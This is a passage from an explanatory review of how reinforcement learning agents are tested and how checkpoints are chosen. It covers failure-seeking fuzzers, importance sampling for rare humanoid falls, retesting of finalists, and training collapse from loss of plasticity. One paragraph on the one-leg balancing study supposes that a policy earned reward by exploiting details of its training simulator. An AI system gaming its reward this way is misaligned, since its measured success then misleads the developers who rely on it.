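| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
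| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Generative model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Priority Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. Its lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search on the simulated humanoid was not statistically significant. MDPFuzz's coverage guidance took about 553 seconds to analyse a single test on the humanoid, so the researchers had to switch it off there.

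In CartPole, the methods that use reward did worse than picking tests at random. When two passing starts both have a return of 500, MDPFuzz measures no sensitivity to the change between them, and an altered start has a lower return only if the agent fails. The researchers also gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 starts that the agent had passed. The failures were clustered, so small changes to these starts probably kept much of the search in safe areas.

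Reward was much more informative in Mountain Car, where returns were low all around the region of failure. MDPFuzz found a failure there after 96 tests, not counting 2,000 preparatory tests. At that agent's failure rate, the same number of random tests as in the preparatory phase would have a 67% chance of finding a failure.

The main risk of testing hard cases first is that people may misjudge what is hard. The Mountain Car failures were centred some way to the right of the valley bottom, which probably explains why the method needed so many more tests in Mountain Car than in CartPole. When Lin and colleagues tested agents from three training algorithms in each of three environments, they mostly found clusters of failures where they had expected them. They also found isolated failures elsewhere, which only the evenly spaced tests could reach, and those tests found them slowly. The experiments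 don't show how much of the overall advantage came from testing hard cases first and how much from even spacing.

### Six methods with 12 hours each

Finding one failure quickly doesn't guarantee that a method will find many. Kang and colleagues gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on three agents and repeated every search five times. They used an updated MDPFuzz from the replication study, because simpler search rules had often done better there than coverage guidance. They also included SeqDivFuzz, which ends a test early if its sequence of states resembles earlier ones. The table shows the number of distinct crashes, with the percentage of tests that produced one in brackets:

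| Method | Mountain Car | Two-legged walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| Generative model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

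MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, largely because it spends no time on analysis. The ranking in CARLA is less certain because several methods' results varied by more than half from run to run.

The percentages separate the quality of the tests from the speed of the tool. They are also a fairer measure of CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, which ran out of starting states to explore on the simpler tasks before the 12 hours were over. Per test, both did slightly better than random testing in Mountain Car but worse on the walker and in CARLA, so their slowness was not the only problem. Quality-diversity search had the highest percentage on the walker, so it would be a better choice than random testing where each test is expensive, for example on a physical robot.

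A tool can find many crashes of only a few types. Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by the agent's behaviour. In CARLA, the crashes from MDPFuzz formed two groups, compared with an average of 6.2 for random testing and 8.4 for SeqDivFuzz. But on the walker, SeqDivFuzz produced two groups and random testing 15.8, so a tool designed to find varied crashes doesn't always do so. The methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting states, so when one tool stops finding failures, that is weak evidence that none remain.

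### Which kinds of coverage help to find failures?

The tools count different things, and most of them combine coverage with some other guide:

| What the tool counts | Tool | Evidence on finding failures |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract states in an episode | STARLA | More faults than random testing, but as input to a failure predictor |
| Density of visited states | Original MDPFuzz | No gain on any of seven tasks at equal numbers of tests |
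| Prediction error on visited states | CureFuzz | Fewer crashes than random testing in 12 hours on all three tasks |
| Similarity of state sequences | SeqDivFuzz | Fewer crashes than random testing in 12 hours on all three tasks |
| Variety of behaviour | Quality-diversity search | More crashes per test than random testing, with low reward as an additional guide |
| Spacing of starting conditions | Priority Random Testing | Earlier first failure, with hard cases tested first |

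The most direct evidence on coverage comes from two comparisons of MDPFuzz with a version that lacked coverage guidance. Pang and colleagues found that the guidance helped, but Mazouni and Gotlieb found no benefit when they repeated the comparison with the same number of tests for both versions. In tests by He and colleagues, CureFuzz found more faults, and more types of fault, than the best earlier method, but Kang and colleagues' results don't support this as a general advantage.

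Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, could also guide the search. Testers originally developed it for networks such as image classifiers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes versions for reinforcement learning that add up activations over many episodes, along with similar measures for states and actions. None of the six tools in the table uses neuron coverage to guide its search. Pang and colleagues decided against it because it requires access to the network and evaluates each input separately, while a crash develops over a sequence of states.

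Neuron activations can still help recognise a failure. Pang and colleagues found that crash sequences produced different activation patterns from normal ones. A detector based on these patterns scored at least 0.78 for each system, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this doesn't show that activating more neurons during testing would reveal more crashes.

The most successful tools used information about where failures were likely, whether from a failure predictor, a falling reward or a person's knowledge of the task. Novelty alone was a poor substitute for this information. Novelty may be more useful for finding different types of failure once a tester has found some, which matters if the failures will be used as training data.

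### Testing more than one length of training

The Super Mario Bros. researchers tested checkpoints from several points in the same training run, but none of these studies did. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained each agent once, for 50,000 steps in CartPole and 90,000 in Mountain Car. Pang and colleagues, and later Mazouni and Gotlieb, tested finished agents. Lin and colleagues retrained their agents until the failure rate was low enough for the experiment, and tested only the final agents. The studies therefore can't show whether longer training removes the failures these tools find.

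The closest evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who tested the walker before and after 50,000 more updates on recorded experience. Steps from crashes made up a tenth of this experience, but each was ten times as likely to be drawn as other steps, so they supplied about half of the training samples.

When the crashes came from quality-diversity search, the same tool found 41.5% fewer crashes afterwards. On a separate set of 1,000 random tests, however, the failure rate rose slightly, from 1.6% to 1.9%, and the agent had previously passed 15 of the 19 tests that it now failed.

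Retesting with the tool that supplied the training data can also be misleading. After the agent trained on crashes from CureFuzz, CureFuzz still found 804 crashes, but the number found by random testing rose from 4,399 to 6,502. When the agent trained instead on the more varied starting states from SeqDivFuzz, all six testing methods found fewer crashes, with reductions of 2% to 80%.

A practitioner comparing checkpoints needs random tests from the expected starting states to estimate how often each will fail in use. The failure rate from a guided search can't provide this estimate because the search targets failures. In CARLA, 15.2% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 6.6% of random tests. After estimating the rates, the practitioner can use guided tests to help locate the failures. Most fuzzers choose new tests based on how the agent did on earlier ones, so two checkpoints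 would face different tests. Priority Random Testing chooses its tests without running the agent, so a practitioner can run every checkpoint on the same tests and see which failures further training removed and which it introduced.

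## Simulated humanoids: rare falls and the choice between checkpoints

The rarer an agent's failures are, the more random tests it takes to estimate how often they occur. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), used about 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A learning curve can't show falls this rare. Even if the agent received zero return whenever it fell, its average return would be less than a thousandth of a percent below that of an agent that never fell.

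### How many clean episodes are enough?

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the probability of n episodes without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

Suppose a tester wants to show that p is below some limit ε. An agent exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of getting through 1/ε episodes without a failure, so a clean record shorter than that is very weak evidence. For 95% confidence, e^(−nε) must be at most 0.05, which gives

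n ≥ ln(20) / ε ≈ 3/ε

Showing that the humanoid falls less than once in 110,000 episodes would therefore take about 330,000 test episodes without a fall, more than the agent had in training. If it fell once, the test would need about 4.7/ε episodes, or 520,000. The sample sizes used to map success rates in Racetrack are far too small here.

A tester might reasonably run as many test episodes as training episodes, which here means 300,000. If the agent falls about once in 110,000 episodes, those tests would contain 2.7 falls on average, but about 6.5% of the time they would contain none. Uesato and colleagues warn that random testing can miss all failures this way, and that people may then deploy an unsafe agent.

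### Learning from the falls of weaker checkpoints

Testing would go faster if the humanoid started mainly in positions where it is likely to fall. A neural network could learn to recognise those positions, but like STARLA's failure predictor, it would need examples of failures, and the finished agent rarely falls.

Uesato and colleagues got their examples from earlier checkpoints of the same agent, which fell much more often. The method works as follows:

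1. Record where each training episode started and whether the agent fell.
2. Train a network on these records to predict f(x), the probability of a fall from starting state x.
3. Generate many possible starting states and calculate f(x) for each, which requires no simulation.
4. Run the finished agent mainly from the states with high predictions.

The records come from training that has to happen anyway, so they add no simulation time. To find a single fall, the tester tries the states with the highest predictions first. On the humanoid, this took a median of 33 episodes, compared with about 110,000 for random testing.

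### Turning guided tests into a failure rate

Guided tests produce more falls than normal use would, and importance sampling corrects for this by giving each fall a weight. If D(x) is the usual probability of starting in x and q(x) is the probability with which the tester picks it, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ × D(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a fall and 0 otherwise. A start that the tester picks 500 times as often as usual counts for one five-hundredth as much. On average, the extra tests and the smaller weights cancel exactly, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor. The only condition is that the tester sometimes picks every start from which a fall is possible.

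Suppose one start in 1,000 is awkward, and the humanoid falls from awkward starts once in 110 episodes and never from the others. Its overall rate is then one in 110,000. A tester who runs 10,000 random episodes will probably see no falls, since the expected number is 0.09. If half of the 10,000 tests begin from awkward starts instead, about 45 of them will end in a fall. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

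45 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.000009

which is again about one in 110,000.

The variance of the estimate depends on how the tester divides the tests among the starts. If f*(x) is the true probability of falling from x, the part of the variance that the tester can influence is the sum of D(x)² f*(x) / q(x) over all starts. The choice of q that makes this sum smallest is

q*(x) ∝ D(x) √f*(x)

If the agent falls 100 times as often from one start as from another equally common one, the tester should therefore pick the first ten times as often. Picking it 100 times as often would leave too few tests for the safer starts. A fall from one of those would then have a very large weight and make the estimate jump. The true f* is unknown, so the tester uses the network's prediction f. The tester can draw from the resulting distribution by generating starts in the usual way and keeping each with a probability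 proportional to √f(x).

With this kind of guidance, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, while random testing needed about 510,000. The second figure can be checked from the fall rate of one in 110,000 episodes, which gives an average of 4.6 falls in 510,000 episodes. The estimate is off by more than a factor of three if the tester sees fewer than two falls or more than 13, which has a probability of about 5.5%.

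The researchers also tested a driving agent in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They report that across the two tasks, guided testing was several orders of magnitude faster and took minutes to hours instead of days. On the humanoid, the reduction was that large only for finding a first fall, which took over 3,000 times fewer episodes. Estimating the failure rate took 34 times less testing, which cut it from longer than the agent's training to a twentieth of that training.

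### When early falls are a poor guide

The method relies on early and late checkpoints failing in related ways. This is plausible for a humanoid that keeps roughly the same way of standing as it improves, because a starting state that always makes a weak agent fall may still make a strong one fall occasionally. Two checkpoints from one run are also more likely to share weaknesses than two separately trained agents. For example, the separately trained humanoids that fell when they took over from one another had each learned to balance in a different posture.

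The assumption fails if the agent switches to a new technique late in training, or if it overcomes its old weaknesses and develops new ones, as the Super Mario Bros. agents did when researchers retrained them near their failures. Data from very early checkpoints can also be uninformative, because an agent that falls from every start provides no evidence about which starts are harder.

In the example above, suppose the predictor has missed a second group of dangerous starts. The tester begins half of the tests from starts that the predictor classifies as ordinary, and a fall from one of these has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. One such fall in 10,000 tests would add 0.0002 to the estimate, 22 times as much as all 45 expected falls together. Until one happens, the estimate looks low and stable, so a long series of guided tests with consistent results does not prove that the predictor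 has found all the dangerous starts.

If a tester reserves half of the tests for ordinary starts, finding the missed group takes only about twice as many episodes as it would with random testing. A tester who never used ordinary starts would never find the group, and the estimate would stay too low no matter how many tests they ran.

The starting state may also have little influence on whether the agent falls. If a random push halfway through the episode causes most falls, f*(x) is about the same for every x and even a perfect predictor is useless. For rare failures, the largest possible saving in episodes is approximately

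E[f*(x)] / (E[√f*(x)])²

where both averages are over the usual starts. This ratio is 1 if all starts are equally dangerous. If all the falls come from one start in 1,000, and all the starts in that group are equally dangerous, it is 1,000.

### Fifty checkpoints from one training run

In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues used the method to choose among 50 checkpoints from a single training run. They first tried random testing with 500,000 episodes, or 10,000 per checkpoint if divided evenly. In these tests, 36 of the 50 checkpoints never failed, so there was no reason to prefer one of the 36 over another.

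If a checkpoint completes 10,000 episodes without a failure, we can rule out a failure rate above about one in 3,300 with 95% confidence. But a checkpoint that fails once in 20,000 episodes has a 61% chance of passing this test, and one that fails once in 110,000 has a 91% chance. A developer who picked at random from the 36 checkpoints that passed could easily get one that fails once in 20,000 episodes. When the researchers ran 160,000 episodes for each checkpoint, only two still had no failures, so at least 34 of the 36 had passed only because the test was too short.

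Guided testing identified a checkpoint more than three times as robust as the one random testing would have selected. With random testing, it would take about 440,000 episodes per checkpoint to distinguish a failure rate of three in 110,000 from one in 110,000 by two standard errors. Testing all 50 checkpoints this way would take about 22 million episodes, more than 70 times the length of the humanoid's training.

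Robustness also didn't rise steadily during training, and a developer who trained for as long as possible and kept the last policy would have discarded a safer one. Choosing the training length in advance wouldn't have solved this, because nobody could have known which checkpoint would be the most robust. It was better to save many checkpoints and measure their failure rates, which guided testing made practical.

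This result shows that a developer can't assume failures will keep getting rarer after the learning curve flattens. It comes from one run, so it can't establish how often the final checkpoint is a bad choice.

### Balancing on one leg

Reward can also be a poor guide to choosing a checkpoint when failures are common enough to see in a few hundred trials. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, to follow movements that include standing on one leg. Its inputs include where the robot's centre of mass is heading relative to the supporting foot, calculated from joint sensors and a gyroscope.

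The paper counts an attempt as successful only if the robot meets several conditions during the part of the movement that calls for one leg, which lasts about 3.3 seconds. It must not fall, hop on the supporting foot or touch the ground with the other one, and it must stay close to the intended movement. Eight general-purpose humanoid policies released by other groups each failed on all 90 test movements. The strongest, SONIC, stayed upright in 81% of them, but only by hopping or putting its other foot down. Counting only falls would have made SONIC look fairly good at balancing on one leg.

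Training lasted 400,000 iterations and produced hundreds of checkpoints. The reward levelled off once the policy could follow the movements, and from then on it had essentially no correlation with the rate of clean stances. That rate varied widely even between neighbouring checkpoints. To choose one, Zhou and colleagues did the following:

1. They divided 900 movements into 720 for training, 90 for validation and 90 for the final test. Each set had the same mix of squat depths, foot heights and supporting legs.
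2. They ran every checkpoint on the 90 validation movements with simulated sensor errors and delays, using ten random seeds for the noise. This makes 900 trials per checkpoint.
3. They kept the checkpoint with the most clean stances and measured its performance on the 90 test movements.

The winning checkpoint came from iteration 262,000. The two simplest rules, taking the last checkpoint or the one with the highest reward, would each have picked a different policy. On the test movements, the winning checkpoint held a clean stance in 89 of 90 trials without noise and in 61.8% of trials with noise. Choosing a checkpoint by noise-free trials alone would have hidden much of the difficulty.

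Averaging may not be the only reason why reward was such a poor guide. The researchers trained the policy in one simulator, IsaacSim, and tested it in another, MuJoCo, so a checkpoint could have earned its reward partly by exploiting details of IsaacSim that are different in MuJoCo. This is another reason not to rely on the training reward if the agent will be used outside the simulator it was trained in.

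The learning curve for episode length was enough to identify the two designs that couldn't learn the task, but not to choose among the other seven. Training episodes levelled off at an average of 382 steps out of 500 when the policy had no information about the centre of mass, and at 416 when it lacked only the velocity part. The complete policy and six other variants all reached between 465 and 490 steps, yet their rates of clean stances without noise ranged from 73.3% to 98.9%.

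One failure in 90 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. The benchmark is suited to testing whether a robot can balance at all, but a developer who needed to rule out rare falls would have to run many more tests. Zhou and colleagues also ran the chosen policy on a real G1, where it held a range of poses, but they didn't measure its success rate there.

### Shortlisting checkpoints without running the robot

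On a physical robot, 900 five-second trials would take 75 minutes per checkpoint, not counting resets between trials. This is impractical for hundreds of checkpoints, so developers need a faster way to narrow the choice. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) propose one in *RACE* for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. Developers of these robots face the same choice between saved policies, although they don't train them with reinforcement learning.

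The usual quick measure for such robots is validation loss, which is based on the average difference between the policy's actions and those in demonstrations kept out of training. It can mislead in the same way as average reward. Kim and colleagues disturbed one policy's actions in two ways, either slightly throughout the task or more strongly only while the robot was aligning a lid with a box. Each disturbance changed the mean squared error by about 2.5%, but the first lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the second by 40.

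RACE tolerates a deviation if it is no larger than the differences between successful demonstrations in similar situations. Each step of a demonstration receives a score pₜ between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the deviation is within this tolerance. The score for the whole demonstration is

S = (1/T) Σ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ

where the sum runs over its T steps. One serious mistake lowers every later term, since the robot would probably not have reached the later situations after making it.

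In simulation, each training run produced 12 checkpoints. RACE's first choice was the best checkpoint in 44% of runs, compared with 31% for validation loss. The best checkpoint was among RACE's top five in 95% of runs, so the method is much better at producing a shortlist than at identifying the best one. On a real robot arm, validation loss ranked the checkpoints of one type of policy almost in reverse order of their success, while RACE's ranking broadly agreed with it. But this comparison was rather imprecise, because each checkpoint had only 30 trials per task, giving its measured success rate a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

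Reinforcement learning agents often have no demonstrations to compare with. Kim and colleagues also tried recordings of another policy's successful episodes, and the best checkpoint then ranked in the top five in 90% of runs. This suggests a similar method could work with an agent's own recorded successes, though an agent that had found a different and better technique might score low. Kim and colleagues stress that the shortlisted checkpoints still need to be tested in actual use, because the score doesn't estimate the success rate.

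### Picking a lucky checkpoint

The more checkpoints a developer compares, the more likely it is that the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose 200 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 62%, and the developer tests each in 900 independent trials. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The highest of the 200 measured rates would be, on average, about 2.75 standard errors above the true rate, or about 66.4%.

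The effect could be larger in the single-leg study, because ten trials of the same movement are not fully independent. If repeating a movement with different noise gave no new information, the effective number of trials would be 90, and the selected checkpoint's score could be too high by as much as 14 points. Chance may also explain some of the swings between neighbouring checkpoints. Developers face the same problem when they pick a language model checkpoint by its benchmark score.

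Zhou and colleagues kept this luck out of the published success rates by reporting results from 90 separate test movements. But a separate test set doesn't improve the choice of checkpoint. If a slightly worse checkpoint scores highest on the validation movements by luck, the test measures its success rate correctly, and the developer still deploys the worse policy. To find out whether another checkpoint is better, the developer has to test several of the top-scoring checkpoints again.

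### Testing the finalists again

In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example of a winner that lost its lead. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that corrects the actions of an existing robot policy, which stays fixed. In one simulated experiment, the network learned to help a two-armed robot with four tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, hanging up a mug, moving a playing card and turning a switch.

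They had 181 checkpoints, saved between 1.00 and 2.80 million training updates. Testing them all on 100 scenes of each of the four tasks would have taken 72,400 episodes, so they eliminated most of the checkpoints in stages. They first ran every checkpoint on 20 mug scenes and kept 32. They then compared these on 50 scenes each of the mug and switch tasks and kept six finalists, which they tested on 100 scenes of all four tasks. The whole search took 7,980 episodes.

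The saving has a price, since a checkpoint that did badly on 20 mug scenes had no chance to show that it was good at the other tasks. The final scores also reuse the scenes that decided who reached the final, which favours checkpoints that happened to do well on those scenes. Huang and colleagues point out that their results aren't corrected for this. They later ran three of the finalists on 200 scenes per task:

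| Updates (millions) | Success, 100 scenes per task | Success, 200 scenes per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 86.25% | 83.25% |
| 1.20 | 88.25% | not retested |
| 1.49 | 88.00% | 84.13% |
| 1.56 | 89.25% | not retested |
| 1.73 (winner) | 89.50% | 83.00% |
| 2.43 | 88.75% | not retested |
| Robot policy without corrections | 82.00% | 74.63% |

The 6.5-point fall in the winner's success rate does not by itself show that the choice was lucky, because the uncorrected policy fell by even more, so the second set of tests was probably harder. The order of the checkpoints is more informative. In the first test, the winner was 1.5 points ahead of the checkpoint at 1.49 million updates and 3.25 points ahead of the one at 1.00 million, but in the second it was behind both. The differences in the second test are small enough to be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that any of the three is better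 than the others.

Repeating exactly the same test can give different results. When the researchers ran one checkpoint again on the same 200 scenes, 16 of the outcomes changed. A finalist's lead of one or two points should therefore count for little until a retest confirms it, preferably on scenes not used in the selection.

The retest also changes the conclusion about how long to train. In the first scores, success rose by 3.25 points between 1.00 and 1.73 million updates, so a developer would have considered those 730,000 updates worthwhile. The second scores show no measurable benefit from them, and Huang and colleagues describe this part of training as a plateau. The developer could have stopped at 1.00 million updates and either saved the remaining computing time or used it for a different training run.

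A retest on the same four tasks can't show how the policy does on others. A correction network trained on those four tasks reduced the robot's success rate on 12 new tasks from 71% to 25%. More varied training helped in a separate experiment with one-armed robots, where the researchers trained correction networks on 112 tasks and tested them on 18 others. But the best length of training still depended on which tasks they looked at. One version succeeded in 59.8% of episodes on the 18 other tasks after about 121,000 updates, but in only 53.7% after 481,000. On its training tasks, it reached 94.7% after 481,000 updates, compared with about 85% to 87% for two similar runs that stopped at 121,000.

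The drop from 59.8% to 53.7% comes from a single run, and a second version of the network kept improving on the 18 tasks over the same period, so neither length of training was best for both. To choose a checkpoint for new tasks, a developer would have had to test each version on tasks kept out of training, because success on the training tasks would have favoured longer training even for the first version.

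## What happened when training continued: delayed learning, collapse and a lasting weakness in Go

Whether a longer run helps depends on what is holding the agent back. In the simplest case, the agent hasn't yet received any reward to learn from.

### A flat curve before the first success

In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train agents to find an invisible target in a corner of a small simulated maze. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 at every other step, and an episode ended after 200 steps if the agent hadn't reached it. At first, almost every episode lasted the full 200 steps. Then performance improved steeply. The length of this initial flat period varied randomly between agents and didn't affect how they learned afterwards.

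A new agent moves more or less at random. PPO raises the probability of actions that led to a higher return than expected, but while every episode returns 0, the returns provide no basis for favoring one action over another. Once the agent reaches the target by chance, PPO makes the actions on that route more likely. The agent then succeeds more often and has more successes to learn from, so the curve rises quickly.

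Suppose random movement reaches the target in one episode out of 1,000. The average wait is then 1,000 episodes, but by the formula used for the humanoid's rare falls, 37% of agents wait longer than that and 5% wait longer than 3,000. A patience rule of 1,000 episodes would therefore end more than a third of the runs before they had begun to learn, through bad luck alone. An agent that has failed 3,000 times still needs another 1,000 episodes on average, so a long flat stretch is no evidence that it can't learn. If the developer doesn't know the probability of success, however, a long wait suggests that this probability may be very small.

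A simple remedy is to start the patience period only after learning has begun. To compare their agents fairly, Liu and Borisyuk similarly trained each one for 6 million steps after its mean episode length first fell below 180 steps. A developer can also set a separate limit on the time before the first success. If an agent reaches that limit, making the first success easier is usually a better use of computing time than training longer. In Kakade and Langford's row of 50 states, for example, starting some episodes close to the goal would help far more than any practical extension of training.

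### A shortcut that agents learned late

The maze also had a shortcut, which the program opened at random in a fixed share of episodes. The flat period was usually shorter for agents that trained with the shortcut open more often, because random movement was more likely to take them to the target.

Liu and Borisyuk saved copies of each agent at 36 points in training and tested them from the same 50 starting positions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed. All the agents quickly learned to do about as well as possible with the shortcut closed. They were slower to learn to use the open shortcut, and how quickly they learned depended on how often it was open during training. By the end, agents used the open shortcut nearly every time if it had been open in at least 30% of training episodes, but only about half the time if it had been open in 10%.

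The average over training episodes would barely reflect this weakness. Suppose the shortcut saves 30 steps. If an agent that trained with it open 10% of the time began to use it every time instead of half the time, its average episode would become shorter by only

0.10 × 0.50 × 30 = 1.5 steps

Liu and Borisyuk think all the agents might have reached the best policy with enough training, but they didn't test this with longer runs. The idea is plausible because the agents kept encountering the open shortcut and sometimes took it, so each further episode with the shortcut open gave them useful practice.

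### Long runs that collapsed

More training is much riskier if the network is deteriorating. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an ant-like simulated robot to walk forwards as fast and efficiently as possible. They ran PPO for 50 million steps, compared with the typical 3 million or so for such tasks, kept the floor friction constant, and repeated the experiment 30 times. Average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode and couldn't relearn how to walk efficiently.

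They also trained a hopping robot and a two-legged walker for up to 100 million steps, and standard PPO's performance again fell substantially. An experiment of the usual length would have ended near the ant's peak, with nothing in the learning curve to suggest that further training would hurt performance.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found similar collapses on other tasks. They trained PPO on six Atari games for 100 million frames and on four simulated robots for 5 million steps, with five random seeds per setting. PPO normally collects a batch of experience, makes several passes over it, and then discards it. When the researchers varied the number of passes, performance collapsed on three of the games and three of the robots. More passes made the collapse happen sooner, but it could also happen with the standard settings. On Phoenix, a shooting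 game, an agent with the usual four passes collapsed in a run of 200 million steps.

These were complete failures. In the Atari games where they occurred, the policy ended up choosing each action with nearly equal probability, whatever was on the screen.

### How a network loses the ability to learn

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn from new data. *Plasticine* (2025) defines plasticity loss as the gradual decline of this ability during training.

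One cause is that parts of the network stop responding. Many networks consist of units that output zero unless their combined input is positive. If a unit outputs zero in every state the agent meets, the gradient through it is also zero, so training can't adjust the weights that feed into it. In the long ant runs, most units became dormant this way, and the remaining weights kept growing, which often slows learning.

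The network's internal description of the state also becomes poorer. Moalla and colleagues measured this by the *rank* of the last hidden layer, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in its activity. The layer had 512 units in the Atari agents, but around a collapse its rank fell to single digits. With so few directions, the network can hardly tell states apart. Once every unit in the layer is dead, the output depends only on constant terms, so it is the same in every state.

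PPO is supposed to prevent sudden changes by limiting, or *clipping*, how far an update can change the probability of each action in the batch. This limit works poorly when the network represents different states in nearly the same way. Moalla and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, x and y, each represented by a single number. Suppose the number is three times as large for y as for x, the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and clipping allows a 10% change. Updates from x can raise the probability of an action in x from 0.50 to 0.55, but the same change in the weights raises its probability in y to about 0.65, a 29% increase. Clipping the updates from y doesn't help, because the updates from x are causing the change.

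A poor representation makes large, unintended changes to the policy more likely, and these can damage the representation further. Moalla and colleagues also tested how well saved networks could learn arbitrary new outputs with a fixed amount of training. The error rose sharply around the collapse, which explains why the agents didn't recover.

The optimiser can add to the problem. PPO normally uses Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the usual settings, the second average changes much more slowly than the first. If the gradient for one weight is steady for a long time and then becomes 100 times larger, Adam's steps grow to more than six times their normal size within about a dozen updates. If both averages changed at the same rate, the steps would never exceed their normal size. When Dohare and colleagues gave both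 averages the same rate, the largest weight changes became much smaller, and performance still declined, but by less.

When an agent collapses on a fixed task, it forgets a policy that used to work, and its loss of plasticity then prevents it from learning a good one again. Saving checkpoints preserves the earlier policy but does not restore the network's ability to learn.

### Changing tasks and fixed tasks

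Much of the research on plasticity uses tasks that change during training, which makes the problem easier to see. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues changed the friction under the ant every 2 million steps, choosing values from 0.02 to 2.00. Any agent should do worse just after a change, because it has to adjust how it walks. With the better methods, return dropped after each change and then recovered. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse.

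Value-based methods have the same problem. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and its extension Rainbow performed poorly on changing Atari tasks, and that only a tiny fraction of their networks' units remained active. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that when tasks changed, plasticity loss was pervasive in methods that, like PPO, learn from the current policy's own experience.

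A developer deciding whether to extend an ordinary run usually has a fixed task, so the long runs with constant friction are the more relevant evidence. Even in those runs, the network's training data keep changing, because as the policy improves, the agent reaches new states and the returns it should expect from old states change. But loss of plasticity on a sequence of different tasks doesn't show whether, or how soon, an agent will collapse on a single task.

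### What prevented the collapse

Dohare and colleagues tested L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. It prevented the ant's collapse, but only when the penalty was so strong that the agent got stuck with a mediocre policy. The two-legged walker's performance still declined somewhat. A flat learning curve under L2 regularisation may therefore mean that the penalty is preventing further progress.

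Their own method, *continual backpropagation*, regularly replaces the units that contribute least to the network's output. A new unit starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding it doesn't immediately change the policy. For the ant, it replaced 0.01% of the established units per update, or about one in each 256-unit layer every 39 updates. Combined with a weaker weight penalty, the method kept the ant improving throughout the 50 million steps and prevented the decline in the other two robots.

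To protect the representation directly, Moalla and colleagues penalised the squared change in the inputs to the last hidden layer's units between the policy that collected a batch and the updated policy. With this penalty, they no longer saw collapses on Phoenix or Name This Game, another of the affected Atari games. Changing Adam's averages improved the representations but didn't prevent collapse.

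Sharing most layers between the policy and value networks helped on these two games but caused a collapse on Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Sharing became harmful in Phoenix too when the researchers hid 90% of the rewards. Juliani and Ash also found that several remedies developed for other settings failed, and that some did worse than no remedy. The methods they call "regenerative" helped consistently.

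*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, October 2026) suggests a different explanation for some of these results. In tasks with continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve whose width, σ, shrinks as the agent explores less. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the training objective in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradients become about ten times larger and the curvature about 100 times larger. A learning rate that worked well at first can then be far too high.

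The researchers repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 seeds and found that reward and σ collapsed together. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse in reward, but the agent stagnated at just over 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. When they instead made σ in standard PPO follow the values from PPO with L2 regularisation, the two performed about equally well. Extra exploration also helped an agent adapt after the researchers locked one joint of a robot arm, both in simulation and on a real robot.

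Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why many of the remedies work, but that is too strong as a general explanation. The Atari agents choose from a list of actions, so they have no σ, and their actions were more random after the collapse rather than less. For robots with continuous actions, though, σ is easy to record, and a steady fall may be an early warning of collapse.

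The same paper gives a reason to test remedies under the conditions in which the agent will be used. Dohare and colleagues compared policies that still chose actions partly at random, and found that continual backpropagation did best. When Grieco and colleagues removed this randomness, as developers often do before deployment, continual backpropagation earned an average reward 20% lower than L2 regularisation did.

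### Waiting for a recovery

After a sharp drop in return, a developer has to decide whether to wait. Some declines are temporary, as in the partner-coordination experiments, but the ant's return didn't recover in the remaining 30 million steps.

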